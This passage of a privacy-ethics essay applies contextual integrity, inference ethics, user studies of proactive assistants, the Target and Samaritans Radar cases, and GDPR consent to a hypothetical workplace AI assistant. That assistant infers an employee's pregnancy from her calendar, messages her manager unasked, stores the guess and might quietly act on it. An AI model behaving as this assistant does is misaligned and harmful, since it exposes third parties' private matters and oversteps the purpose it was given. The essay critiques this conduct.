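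Nissenbaum borrowed from the political philosopher Michael Walzer the idea that each sphere of life has its own standards for who should get what, so that money, for example, should not buy a court's verdict. She applied this to information and described two kinds of norm, which Zimmer (2005) illustrates in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may ask or reveal in a setting, so a doctor may ask a patient's age but a bank teller may not. Norms of distribution govern who may pass information on, so a friend may hear about someone's sexual history but should not repeat it. Maya's team can properly know that she declined a trip, but that does not determine who may pass on what the refusal suggests.

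### The five parameters

Internet2, a consortium of American universities, has published extracts from Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*. In the book she describes each flow of personal information by five parameters:

- The **subject** is the person whom the information is about.
- The **sender** passes it on.
- The **recipient** gets it.
- The **information type** is its subject matter, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a meeting time.
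- The **transmission principle** is the condition under which it passes from sender to recipient, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. Nissenbaum's examples include need, purchase and reciprocity, where information flows both ways. A street camera removes reciprocity even if it shows only what any passer-by could see, because people can see a passer-by looking at them but can't see who is watching through the camera. Consent is one of many transmission principles, and some flows are proper without it, as when tax officials require people to report their earnings.

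Senders and recipients act in roles. If Maya's manager is also a friend, Maya might mention a pregnancy over dinner and expect the manager not to use it at work. Nissenbaum defines settings mainly by their purposes, such as curing disease in healthcare, so a conversation between doctor and patient belongs to healthcare even if it happens on the phone at a bus stop.

A privacy question is ambiguous if it leaves out a parameter. Whether it is acceptable to share a student's attendance record, for example, depends on who shares it, with whom and on what terms. Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin therefore ask survey participants about complete flows. One example in Nissenbaum's 2025 lecture slides, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, is whether a professor may tell the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. Two large studies of this kind found that people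 pay attention to all five parameters, and that different people fill in missing ones differently.

### Steps for judging a practice that breaks a norm

The 2010 book sets out nine steps for judging a new practice. Kumar (2024), in a guide for qualitative researchers, calls the first five descriptive and the last four prescriptive. In Maya's case they run as follows:

1. Describe the practice as flows of information. The assistant reads staff calendars and chats, and sends managers suggestions drawn from them.
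2. Identify the setting, which here is employment.
3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
4. Identify the transmission principles. The assistant writes unasked, and Maya doesn't know about it.
5. Find the existing norms and note where the practice departs from them. Employees usually announce their own pregnancies, at a time they choose.
6. Make a first assessment. A departure is a prima facie violation, meaning that it counts as wrong unless someone can justify it.
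7. Consider the harms, the threats to freedom, and the effects on power, fairness and equality.
8. Consider how the practice affects the purposes of the setting.
9. Recommend for or against it.

The list has no separate step for the type of information, although that is the parameter an inference changes.

Nissenbaum admits that without the last three steps the theory would be "inherently conservative", because every new practice breaks some habit. She still favours existing norms by default, because they usually reflect a compromise between many interests, but defenders of a new practice can overcome this default by showing that the practice is morally better. For example, a rule that doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials breaks strict confidentiality, but it serves the purposes of healthcare.

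Step 8 distinguishes this approach from ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. An employer who wants healthy recruits has a real interest in medical records, which might count for a lot in a simple weighing. Nissenbaum replies that patients who feared such disclosure would lie to their doctors or stay away, harming their own health and other people's. Sharing the records with employers would therefore undermine the purpose of keeping them.

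### One inference, three recipients

Suppose the assistant sends three people, in turn, its conclusion that Maya may be pregnant. The subject, the sender and the type of information are the same each time, and none of the three asked for it. Only the recipient changes, and the norm that applies changes as a result.

| Recipient | Usual norm | Departure from the norm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | She may know anything about her own health | Her employer's software is an odd sender | The message exposes her to nobody new, though she may object that her employer's system holds the conclusion |
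| A colleague | Colleagues hear it from Maya, if she wants them to | Sender and transmission principle | Violation, and no purpose of the workplace justifies it |
| Her manager | The manager hears it from Maya, when she tells them or asks for leave | Sender and transmission principle | Violation, which the employer might defend as planning for cover |

The judgment about the message to Maya holds only if she is the only one who reads it. If the notification appears while she is sharing her screen in a meeting, everyone there becomes a recipient.

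The message to the manager needs the later steps, because the employer has an argument for it. Someone must do Maya's work while she is away, and early warning helps. But the manager also decides which projects Maya gets, and can act on the guess before she has said anything. The purposes of the workplace count against the message too. Arranging cover requires a date, which Maya has already given by asking to finish the handover by the end of February, and the reason for her absence adds nothing to the plan. If staff learn that the assistant reads their calendars this way, some will also stop recording appointments honestly, and the calendars will become less useful for scheduling. That seems to me the stronger argument, because even an employer who cared nothing for Maya's feelings would have reason to accept it.

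If Maya tells her manager herself, the subject, recipient and information are the same as before, but the sender and transmission principle now match the norm, so nobody has violated her privacy. Someone who equates privacy with secrecy would have to count both cases as a loss of privacy.

The assistant's actual message said only that Maya might be going on leave. If the company classes this as staffing information, the flow looks ordinary. PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* defines the information type as the "semantic type or subject matter" of what flows. This doesn't settle whether the subject matter of a hint is what it literally says or what the reader will understand from it. The second reading is better because the norm exists to control what the manager learns. But it requires the company to predict what a manager will infer, and the experiments on inferential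 leaks suggest this is easy to get wrong.

### Which norms govern something nobody sent?

Maya shared her calendar entries, and the assistant inferred from them that she may be pregnant, which neither she nor anyone else had told it. Someone applying the theory has to decide whether the norms for calendar entries or the norms for news of a pregnancy apply to this inference.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, compares data to a food chain in which "higher-order" data come from "lower-order" data, as larger animals live on smaller ones. She retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. At a party, a priest mentions that the first person who confessed to him had committed murder. A guest later greets the priest and mentions having been the first to confess to him. Anyone who heard both remarks can infer that this guest committed murder.

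Nissenbaum writes that companies usually assume the rules for source data also apply to anything inferred from them. Companies say that they acquired the source data legitimately, that the data are theirs to use or sell, and that drawing inferences from them therefore harms nobody's privacy. On this view, a health insurer that buys a fitness-tracking company can treat its predictions about a customer's heart disease as freely as the step counts behind them. Her best-known case is Target, an American retailer that analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. The company's reasoning would give information about a pregnancy only the weak protection given to a shopping list. Many people instead feel that a list of vitamins and toiletries deserves more protection once someone can infer a pregnancy from it.

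Nissenbaum argues that harmless facts do not automatically make an inference from them acceptable, and that an unacceptable inference does not automatically put the facts off limits. The logic or statistics that make an inference possible have no bearing on whether anyone ought to make or share it. If Facebook may learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, it may not predict it from a list of friends just because its software can. She compares the problem to fertiliser bombs, which nobody would defend building on the ground that each ingredient is harmless. Concern about these bombs led the US government to propose in 2011 that people buying more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate, one of the ingredients, should have to register, but it did not propose a ban.

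For Maya, this suggests treating the conclusion and the sources differently. The norms for news of a pregnancy should apply to the conclusion however the assistant reached it, so the assistant should not send it to her manager. Applying those norms to the wine-tasting entry would be a mistake, because her colleagues need to know how many people are coming. Solove's objection to lists of sensitive data would also apply, since nearly every entry in the calendar would become health data. The ammonium nitrate proposal would have avoided a similar problem by covering only quantities that could be dangerous, so farmers could still buy fertiliser. Similarly, a company could leave the entries visible for scheduling but restrict the assistant from combining them to predict things about staff.

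The five parameters can't express that restriction very well, because it concerns what the recipient does with the information. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, proposed "use" as a sixth parameter. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded, because of corporate takeovers in which a buyer acquires data that the seller could not lawfully have sent it. A use parameter would also help with agents, because it would allow a norm such as "the assistant may read the calendar to find meeting times, but not to predict absences".

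Some conclusions place people in categories that did not exist before. Data brokers sort Americans into groups with names like "Rural everlasting", for older, less educated rural people with little money. Nobody had expectations about who may learn that someone is Rural everlasting, because a broker invented the category. Nissenbaum still wants invented labels to get the same scrutiny as labels like heart disease, since companies use both to decide how to treat people. At work, an assistant could give Maya a high "absence risk" score and send it to her manager without ever writing "pregnant".

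The chain starts with what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks, GPS coordinates and motion-sensor readings. A smart-lighting manufacturer told her group that its system raised no privacy issue because it recorded only light, temperature and motion, although someone could infer from those which rooms people were in. Norms apply to information that people understand, so they do not apply to raw signals. An agent's memory is easier to judge than a sensor network. The General User Model from Shaikh's team, for instance, stores its conclusions as English sentences, so a person can read one and say whether it belongs in a message to a manager.

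### Unjust, missing and disputed norms

One objection to Nissenbaum's presumption in favour of existing norms is that powerful people made many of them. Employers once thought it normal to ask women at interviews whether they planned to have children. An assistant that supplied the answer would have followed the norm of the time and would not have been flagged at step 6. In *Contexts are Political*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) use field theory, a branch of sociology, to describe norms as the outcome of competition between established groups and their challengers. They see digital infrastructure as economic capital in that competition.

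Nissenbaum concedes that practices may be entrenched because they suit the powerful, and that calling them a fair settlement may be naive. She replies that the evaluation in the later steps can condemn an old norm as well as a new practice. That answers the objection in principle, but a practice that breaks no norm doesn't prompt anyone to start the evaluation. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) warns that if a company's practice survives a few challenges in court, people get used to it, and it becomes part of the background against which judges assess the next practice. The court that allowed the 18 months of filming in *Tuggle* saw the same circularity in expectations of privacy.

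Proactive assistants raise the opposite difficulty, since they are so new that few norms apply to them. The usual approach is to compare a new technology to a familiar setting. Supporters of the theory have compared search engines to public libraries, for example, where people expect librarians to keep their reading private. In a 2011 essay, Nissenbaum warned against treating the internet as mainly commercial, which would make marketplace norms the default. But the choice of comparison can decide the case. If Maya's assistant is like a secretary who looks after her diary, it should keep her information private. An employer could as easily compare it to a rota system whose purpose is to warn managers about absences.

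By 2019 Nissenbaum had accepted that many new practices have no good precedent. She now thinks an evaluator can skip the comparison with existing norms, trace the flows, and then consider the interests of those affected, general ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Her 2025 slides recommend this whenever norms are "unclear, contested, or don't exist". The change is sensible, but without the presumption in favour of existing norms, the result depends much more on the evaluator's own values.

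Critics object most strongly to Nissenbaum's normative arguments. Several, including Rule (2019) in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, doubt that these arguments yield definite answers. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes a hypothetical neutral judge trying to apply them to a dispute between a company and a customer. The judge must balance autonomy, democracy, security, efficiency and the pursuit of wealth, with no ranking among them, and each side will describe the setting to suit itself. The article predicts that companies would usually win over the long run, because they have more money and can keep bringing back modified versions of a practice. It doesn't argue that any rival theory would do better.

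Surveys can settle some disagreements about what the norms are. In Martin and Nissenbaum's method, participants rate complete flows from −100 to +100, so a company could ask its own staff to rate the message about Maya. A survey can also show that no shared norm exists. Chen's participants, for example, split over whether researching someone's public posts invades their privacy, and an average would hide that dispute. The prediction about courts is plausible, and it is a good reason not to use the nine steps alone as a legal test. It matters less to an engineer deciding where an assistant may send its messages. The engineer needs to notice that the manager is the wrong recipient, and can do so without ranking democracy against wealth.

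### Conclusions that nobody receives

Suppose instead that the assistant adds "Maya may be pregnant" to its memory and tells no one. Nissenbaum (2007) described contextual integrity as an account of the transfer of personal information, not as a full definition of privacy, so it seems not to apply when no information is transferred.

One reply is to count the company as the recipient. Nissenbaum treats Target and Facebook this way when she explains why customers are appalled at what these companies know about them. Employers normally learn of a pregnancy from the employee, so Maya's employer broke that norm as soon as its system stored the conclusion. But no one at the company has read the entry, and Nissenbaum says that Facebook "knows" things only in a manner of speaking. The strength of the reply depends on who can access the conclusion. If any manager can ask the assistant about Maya's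 plans and get the entry, the company has the information in every way that matters to her. If the software calculates a probability and immediately discards it, it is hard to say that anyone learned anything.

The colleague at the next desk who guesses the same thing and keeps quiet has received no message, so under the theory Maya has no grounds for complaint against him.

A harder case is an assistant that tells nobody its guess but acts on it. It might leave Maya off the list of candidates for a long project, and the manager would see only the names, with no sign that a prediction had shaped the list. A use parameter would cover this. So would the last part of the 2019 article, where Nissenbaum wants companies to answer for "thoughtless derivations" that single people out, and to bear the burden of showing that their computations do no harm. These demands concern what a company concludes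 and does as well as where information goes, so she has in effect extended the theory beyond flows.

### How it differs from the mosaic theory

Nissenbaum wrote in the 2010 book that the legal test of a "reasonable expectation of privacy" is closely related to contextual integrity. The judges in *Maynard* looked at how much information the police had gathered, whereas Nissenbaum looks at who learns what, and on what terms.

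Nissenbaum gives the example of a shopping trolley. Ten strangers each glancing into someone's trolley on different days is different from one company recording its contents ten times. She can object to the first recording, even before the ten together reveal anything, because the recipient is a company instead of a fellow shopper and the information enters a permanent record. Her argument avoids Judge Sentelle's objection that a sum of zeros is zero, since she never claims that harmless parts add up to a wrong. It also avoids Kerr's questions about how many days are too many. But someone must establish what the norms are, which can be as difficult as drawing a line between six days and seven.

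The two approaches give different answers in cases like these:

| Case | Judged by quantity | Judged by norms of flow |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's personal assistant compiles a year of health notes for her to show her doctor | A large and revealing collection | Acceptable, since she and her doctor are the right recipients |
| Someone in human resources forwards one letter from her clinic to her manager | A single record, so no mosaic | Violation |
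| The company keeps three years of everyone's calendars and chats, and the assistant has drawn no conclusions yet | A large and revealing collection | No clear violation, if staff sent the entries to colleagues in the ordinary way |

Counting records completely misses the problem with the clinic letter. The mosaic theory is more useful for the archive of calendars and chats, because a critic can object to the size of the store before the assistant has written anything about anyone. Someone relying on contextual integrity would have to argue that staff shared those entries with colleagues for the week's work, and that keeping them for three years where software can search them changes the terms on which they were shared.

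## When an inference nobody asked for does wrong

By the time the assistant writes to Maya's manager, it has already concluded that she may be pregnant. Contextual integrity gives a clear verdict on the message, but much less guidance on a conclusion that stays inside the system. An assistant can do five things with an inference, and in Maya's case they would be:

1. forming it, by combining her four records into the conclusion that she may be pregnant;
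2. storing it, as an entry in memory;
3. telling the user, if Maya herself uses the assistant;
4. telling someone else, such as her manager;
5. acting on it, for instance by leaving her off the list for a long project.

An assistant can do any of the last four without the others. Target reportedly acted on guesses about its customers' pregnancies while taking care never to mention those guesses. Each act might wrong Maya, and a request would excuse some of them more than others.

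### Working something out

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that people can violate a man's right to privacy by spying on him, but not simply by knowing something about him. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) builds on this with his "Inference Principle", under which anyone who obtained facts legitimately may infer whatever they like from them without violating anybody's right to privacy.

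In one of Mainz's examples, Jones often bores his neighbour Tim with details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and learns that people who own that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones keeps his politics to himself and doesn't know that Tim can infer them from his truck. Mainz sees no violation, because Tim took only legitimate steps. He compares this to Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution of goods is just if it came about by just steps from a just starting point.

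Maya's assistant also obtained its four records properly, so this principle allows it to draw its conclusion. Mainz adds that someone who waives the right to privacy over some facts also waives it over whatever follows from them. That would weaken even Maya's complaint about the message, at least if her manager could already see all four records.

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, take the opposite view. They imagine Annabel, an actress who publishes her DNA to encourage research, without realising that it reveals a rare genetic disorder. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson argue that nobody can waive a right by accident, so Annabel gave up her right to privacy only over what she meant to publish. They accept the surprising consequence that Sherlock Holmes would infringe her right if he met her at a party, knew she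 was hiding something about her health, and tried to deduce it from her stories, even if he told nobody.

They soften this in two ways. An infringement can be justified overall if there are good enough reasons for it, and people have no duty to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef and then serves a terrible coq au vin, the guests can't avoid knowing that the claim isn't true.

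Mainz replies that the duty would still be absurdly demanding. If Tim knew about the link between trucks and votes before Jones moved in, he would have to look away from the driveway and put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones talked about his truck. This is a good objection to a duty on people, who draw conclusions whether they want to or not. It has less force against a duty on a company, which can avoid most such conclusions by not running background synthesis on its staff. The company still has some excuse, because a language model that reads the four entries to find a meeting time might connect them without writing anything down. But if the connection is never recorded and changes nothing, it is close to the mere knowing that Thomson thought harmless.

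A request matters at this stage mainly because it makes somebody responsible. If a manager asks the assistant which employees are pregnant, it is clear who did wrong. When a background process guesses that Maya is pregnant, no one has decided there was a good reason to ask.

### Keeping quiet about it

Suppose Maya has a human assistant who keeps her diary, notices the pattern and says nothing. Most people would call this discretion. Rumbold and Wilson quote a similar case from Jane Jacobs's *The Death and Life of Great American Cities*. Joe Cornacchia, who ran a delicatessen, usually had about a dozen of his neighbours' door keys to hand out to their guests. Jacobs trusted him because he was friendly and didn't think it was his business whom his neighbours let into their homes. Discretion therefore includes not prying as well as not telling. If Cornacchia had kept notes on the guests, his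 neighbours would have had reason to object even if he had never shown them to anyone.

An agent's stored guess is more like the notes than a passing thought. Storing it creates a risk, even if it harms nobody until someone uses it and whoever misuses it is to blame for that harm. A hacker may steal the entry, or a court may order the company to hand it over. Li's team showed that an outsider can work out what is in an agent's memory by making ordinary requests. With the invented figures from Maya's case, a breach at a company with 10,000 such employees would expose 54 pregnant people and start a false rumour about 24 others. None of them would have received anything in return for the risk.

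A court can question a human assistant too, but people forget, and a person would probably describe a hunch as a hunch, whereas someone reading a memory store may mistake a guess for a fact. Whether a human assistant keeps quiet also depends on her character, whereas a company can change the settings that keep an agent quiet, which could release guesses stored years earlier.

Storage without a request also leaves Maya unaware that the entry exists, so she can't correct it or ask anyone to delete it.

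### Telling people about their own health

Suppose an assistant infers something about its user and tells only him. From his searches, messages and food orders, it concludes that he is unusually thirsty and tired, and it suggests a diabetes test. The case for speaking is strong because diabetes is treatable, an early diagnosis helps, and a friend who noticed the same signs would probably say something. Fraud warnings are even easier to defend. If the assistant tells the user that a message supposedly from his bank looks like a scam, he can quickly check by calling the bank, and the warning reveals nothing private about him.

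Health warnings are harder to check, and most could be wrong. In a made-up example, suppose one user in 1,000 has an undiagnosed illness, and the assistant warns 80% of those who have it and 4% of those who don't. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly warn 80 people and needlessly alarm 3,996, so only about 2% of its warnings would be right. Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh's team built, has a lower probability threshold for interrupting when the possible benefit is larger. A system using that rule might send all these warnings because finding an illness early is so valuable.

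An unrequested warning can also take away the choice not to know. Some people whose parent had Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease with no cure, choose not to take the genetic test. If an assistant noticed possible early signs in such a person's typing, telling them would permanently override that choice. A request makes more difference here than in the other four acts, because people usually choose to know by asking. An assistant could first ask whether the user wants to hear about health patterns. But if it asked only after finding one, the question would reveal the finding, so it would have to ask everyone in advance.

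### What ChatGPT users thought of inferences about themselves

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied how people react to such inferences. They built the Reflective Layer, a tool that adapts the General User Model to chat histories. It extracted factual observations from up to 100 of a person's most recent ChatGPT conversations, then had a stronger model draw inferences from those observations. Participants could trace each inference back to the messages behind it. The tool also scored each inference's sensitivity, based on contextual integrity.

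The 18 participants were regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54, and 15 of them used language models daily. Each participant chose one inference that stood out in each of six categories, such as identity, interests and relationships, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. One inference was missing, so participants rated 215 in total, on five-point scales.

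They were more interested than upset, with average scores of 4.33 and 1.67, and their average comfort with the inferences was about 4. One participant said the tool was almost like a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman saw a statement about her perseverance under strain, which the tool had inferred from her messages about caregiving and coursework. It reminded her of those struggles, and she was surprised at how much she had shared with OpenAI.

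Surprise mattered as much as intrusiveness. The 82 inferences that participants found least surprising and least intrusive had an average comfort score of 4.82. The 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17, and the 23 that were both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74. With those 23, participants objected more to how the system could have known something than to what it knew. One woman, whom the tool described as possibly socially isolated, did not deny it, but she had not expected anyone to conclude that from her chats. Annabel is in the same position.

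Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but they did not welcome all of them. They thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to know, and 15 made them uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity and others about unpublished research. Another 22 were both uncomfortable and wrong. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement pasted into a chat as a fact about the participant who pasted it. In another, it treated a single request as a lasting habit. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that people don't regard everything they type as evidence about who they are. For example, someone who brainstorms for an acting class is not necessarily interested in acting.

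Participants also rated their comfort with three uses of each inference.

| Inferences | ChatGPT improving later conversations | Advertisers choosing adverts | Outside apps acting for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 215 | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy were fairly comfortable with ChatGPT using the inferences (3.56). They had chosen to use ChatGPT and could see the benefits. Several feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as health problems, and some wanted to approve each action an outside app took. About half did not clearly distinguish advertisers from outside apps, so the low scores for apps may partly reflect unfamiliarity. The survey paired each recipient with a single use, so it can't show whether people objected to the advertiser or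 to the advertising.

The high comfort scores come from unusually favourable conditions. The participants were familiar with AI, had agreed to have their chats analysed, and saw the results privately. In ordinary use, people rarely see such inferences. But the tool was designed to add the most sensitive inferences, which probably lowered the scores. The study also used its own software, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT itself infers about people.

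Its biggest limitation for Maya's case is that participants judged only inferences about themselves. They were most protective of inferences about relationships, which often involve a partner, a parent or a friend, but the researchers did not ask those people. The researchers also did not ask how participants would feel if an employer received the inferences.

### Help that comes too soon

Most user studies of proactive assistants concern help with the person's current task, and they find that an unrequested message can annoy people even if its content is good. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes PEARL, an agent that helps people play a game. Four of its ten testers complained about interruptions, for example because it commented on each change before they had finished making it. Several of the same people liked its explanations when they had asked for them. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal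 AI* (2026), 13 of 16 people thought the assistant SpotMe generally spoke at appropriate moments. But one felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when it responded to a half-formed thought, and another wanted it to think further ahead.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier two-week study of 18 users in which timing explained 40% of the variation in whether they accepted an assistant's interventions. They accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments that felt right, such as after they expressed frustration. In another study it reviews, of 24 developers, code suggestions at natural pauses made them 17% more efficient. When suggestions came too often, some developers waited for help instead of trying to solve the problem.

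Most participants in these studies liked the assistants. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant on smart glasses with 20 people, and 85% were satisfied with it and willing to use it in daily life. Twenty people also tried *Pro²Assist* (2026), which guides wearers of smart glasses through a task step by step. Eleven found it minimally intrusive, and four found its help too long or excessive. Most of those four already knew the task and wanted shorter messages.

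An assistant that infers a lot at the start, when it knows little about the user, risks losing their trust. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* that early mistakes can be especially damaging to trust, and that repeated bad experiences lead people to ignore suggestions or switch them off. In their study, 34 people reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted to them over several sessions. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) tested an assistant that waited until the user had scrolled past about 20 items, then made an observation about their feed and offered choices. Users rated the acceptability of its proactivity 5.61 out of 7. In an earlier trial, two people said a more proactive version was like "someone looking over my shoulder".

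These small studies had volunteers try an assistant, and its help mostly didn't involve their secrets. The results support waiting for a pause, offering options and keeping messages short. But the ratings measure how welcome a message is to its reader. Maya's manager might be delighted to receive a short, well-timed message about Maya's leave, but it would wrong Maya just as much.

### Telling someone about a friend

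Samaritans Radar is the closest real case to an agent that tells its user what it has inferred about a friend. Samaritans, a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity, launched the web app in 2014. It alerted users when the public tweets of anyone they followed suggested distress or suicidal thoughts, and it monitored those people without asking or telling them. Samaritans said that privacy was not an issue because all the tweets were public. Within days, a petition accused the charity of sharing sensitive information about people's mental health, and Samaritans took the app down permanently nine days after the launch.

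The app's users had asked for its alerts, which drew conclusions about people who had made no such request. A recipient's request therefore does little to excuse a message about someone else. If Maya's manager had asked whether she was pregnant, the assistant would have been just as wrong to answer as it was to send the message unprompted. Only Maya could have made it acceptable, by asking the assistant to tell her manager.

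The stakes can still justify sharing an inference. Rumbold and Wilson discuss a person who works out that his sister has lost her job. Telling the family infringes her privacy, but Rumbold and Wilson think it may be right if the family could then support her. The case for telling someone is much stronger when a friend is at risk of suicide, and a person who noticed the signs and did nothing might regret it for life.

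The brother knows his sister and can judge which relatives would help, or he can speak to her first. Radar alerted any follower who had signed up, whether that was a close friend, an employer or someone who wished the person harm. It also relied on patterns in tweets, so some alerts would have been mistakes, and the person who wrote the tweets would never have known that anyone had received one. An agent could avoid some of these problems by suggesting that its user ring the friend concerned, without giving a diagnosis. But if it doesn't normally suggest calls, the user will guess that something is wrong.

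### Target's pregnancy predictions

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a *New York Times Magazine* article, made Target the standard example of an unwelcome inference. Parents of new babies change their shopping habits, so Target's marketing staff wanted to reach women in the second trimester, before other retailers knew about the baby. They asked Andrew Pole, a company statistician, whether he could identify pregnant customers who did not want Target to know.

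Pole started with women who had disclosed their due dates by joining Target's baby-shower registry. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester and supplements such as calcium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Purchases of scent-free soap and large bags of cotton balls suggested that the birth was near. Pole combined about 25 products into a "pregnancy prediction" score and an estimated due date. He applied this method to every regular female shopper in the national database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant. Duhigg doesn't report how often the score was right. His figure of 87% comes from an employee's description of an invented customer.

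Target then sent trial mailings to some of these women and found that some reacted badly. An unnamed executive told Duhigg that the company began to mix in adverts for things that pregnant women would never buy, so that "the baby ads looked random". Lawn mowers appeared next to nappies, and wineglasses next to baby clothes. The executive said that women used the coupons as long as they didn't think Target had spied on them.

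The best-known part of the story is much less certain. Duhigg reports that a man came into a store near Minneapolis, angry that Target had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes and cribs, and later apologised because she turned out to be pregnant. Duhigg's source was one unnamed employee who had taken part in the conversation. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information but refused to say which. Twelve days after the article's date, Justia's *Should Target Tell Your Loved Ones You Are Pregnant, Or Should You?* (2012) repeated the story as fact.

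Even if the conversation took place, nothing shows that the prediction model chose the daughter's coupons. Eric Siegel, who introduced Pole to Duhigg and ran the conference where Pole had presented his work, called the link unsubstantiated. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports that Siegel also argued that a disguised mailing would not have caught a father's attention. But Target may have sent the daughter's coupons before it started disguising its mailings. Another possibility is that Target sent baby coupons to many teenagers, one of whom happened to be pregnant.

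The disguise matters more and is better supported, because it doesn't rest on one family's story. The executive described it in detail, though Target disputed the article as a whole. Piatetsky quotes a more innocent explanation from the writer Kaiser Fung, that Target mixed its offers because many of the women who received them were not pregnant, and both explanations could be true.

Target could say in its defence that women received discounts on things they needed and that nobody outside the company learned about their pregnancies. The lawn mower may also have protected them, since a partner or parent who opened the booklet would be less likely to guess. But if the executive's account is right, Target had discovered that some women objected and responded by making sure they wouldn't notice, so their continued use of the coupons can't count as acceptance.

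An agent can hide its use of an inference because its user sees only the finished answer. One participant in the Reflective Layer study thought that visible, advert-style recommendations might be less intrusive than a system that quietly changed how it talked to them. If an assistant leaves Maya off a list of candidates because of its guess, it matters little whether the manager asked for the list, because the manager did not ask the assistant to consider that guess. A message about her leave would at least be a record that she could find and dispute.

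## Consent and the legal status of inferred facts

Maya's employer would probably answer her complaint by pointing to the notice that staff accepted when the company introduced the assistant. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act acceptable, as when a patient agrees to surgery. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, requires consent to be informed, specific, freely given and unambiguous. The law also lets people withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it.

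### Can anyone consent to an inference?

Informed consent requires Maya to know what she is agreeing to. She can learn that the assistant reads her calendar, but neither she nor whoever wrote the notice can know that it will connect a wine tasting with a handover. Ogbogu observes that even developers may not know how people will later use a model's ability to infer. A longer notice would not help much. In 2011, Nissenbaum described a "transparency paradox": a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, and few people will read one that includes them.

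Specific consent covers a stated purpose. "Helping you at work" is barely a specific purpose, because almost anything could count as help. Proactive agents make this worse, because they choose what to do with the data after the user has given permission. A company could list every permitted use, but then the agent could no longer offer help that nobody had thought of, which is much of its appeal.

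Consent is freely given only if people can refuse without losing much, which employees often can't. Consumers may have little choice either if a company makes consent a condition of using its service. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned Facebook's practice of combining users' data with records of their activity on other websites and apps. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole service, though the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version. An agent that asked for a single permission covering email, calendar and everything it might infer from them would be hard to reconcile with that ruling.

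Withdrawing consent works better for observations than for inferences, because a conclusion the assistant has already stored may remain. Under the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. It also can't make a manager forget a message they have already read.

### People who were never asked

Many of the people in an agent's memory are not its users. In an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey imagines a smart home assistant that notices a user's spouse coming home late every night and starts recommending supplements for insomnia. The spouse never signed up, so no one asked for their consent. A company could try to ask a spouse, but it could hardly ask everyone who has ever emailed one of its users.

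In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum describe a problem that asking everyone for consent would not solve, which they call the tyranny of the minority. When a few people disclose a trait, a company can learn which visible habits go with it and then predict the trait in everyone who has those habits. Target's pregnancy score worked this way. The paper also cites a study of Facebook profiles in which researchers could infer several traits across a network when only about a fifth of its users had disclosed theirs.

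The minority who volunteer can be very small. Suppose 60% of pregnant employees skip wine tastings. A company that estimated this from 200 pregnant volunteers would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, or about 4.9 with only 100 volunteers. The precision depends on the number of volunteers and hardly at all on how many other people refuse, so Maya's refusal would barely affect the company's ability to make guesses about her.

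Refusal still has some effect, because the company needs facts about Maya herself before it can apply the pattern to her. Keeping her calendar and messages out of the assistant's reach would withhold those facts, but she can't do her job without declining trips and moving meetings where colleagues can see. Volunteers may also differ from people who refuse, which would make the guesses about refusers less accurate, but inaccurate guesses would harm them in a different way.

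### Consent to limited uses

Consent to surgery is meaningful even though patients don't foresee every decision the surgeon will make, because they agree to a particular operation and the surgeon's professional duties still apply to everything else. Barocas and Nissenbaum draw on the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, who treat informed consent as a way to waive particular norms while leaving the rest in place. On this view, consent fails when a company relies on it to replace all the other rules.

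Maya could sensibly agree to let the assistant read her calendar to find meeting times if the company had already barred it from drawing conclusions about health and from sending other people unrequested messages about her. She wouldn't have to foresee that it might guess she was pregnant, because the limit would exclude that guess however the assistant arrived at it.

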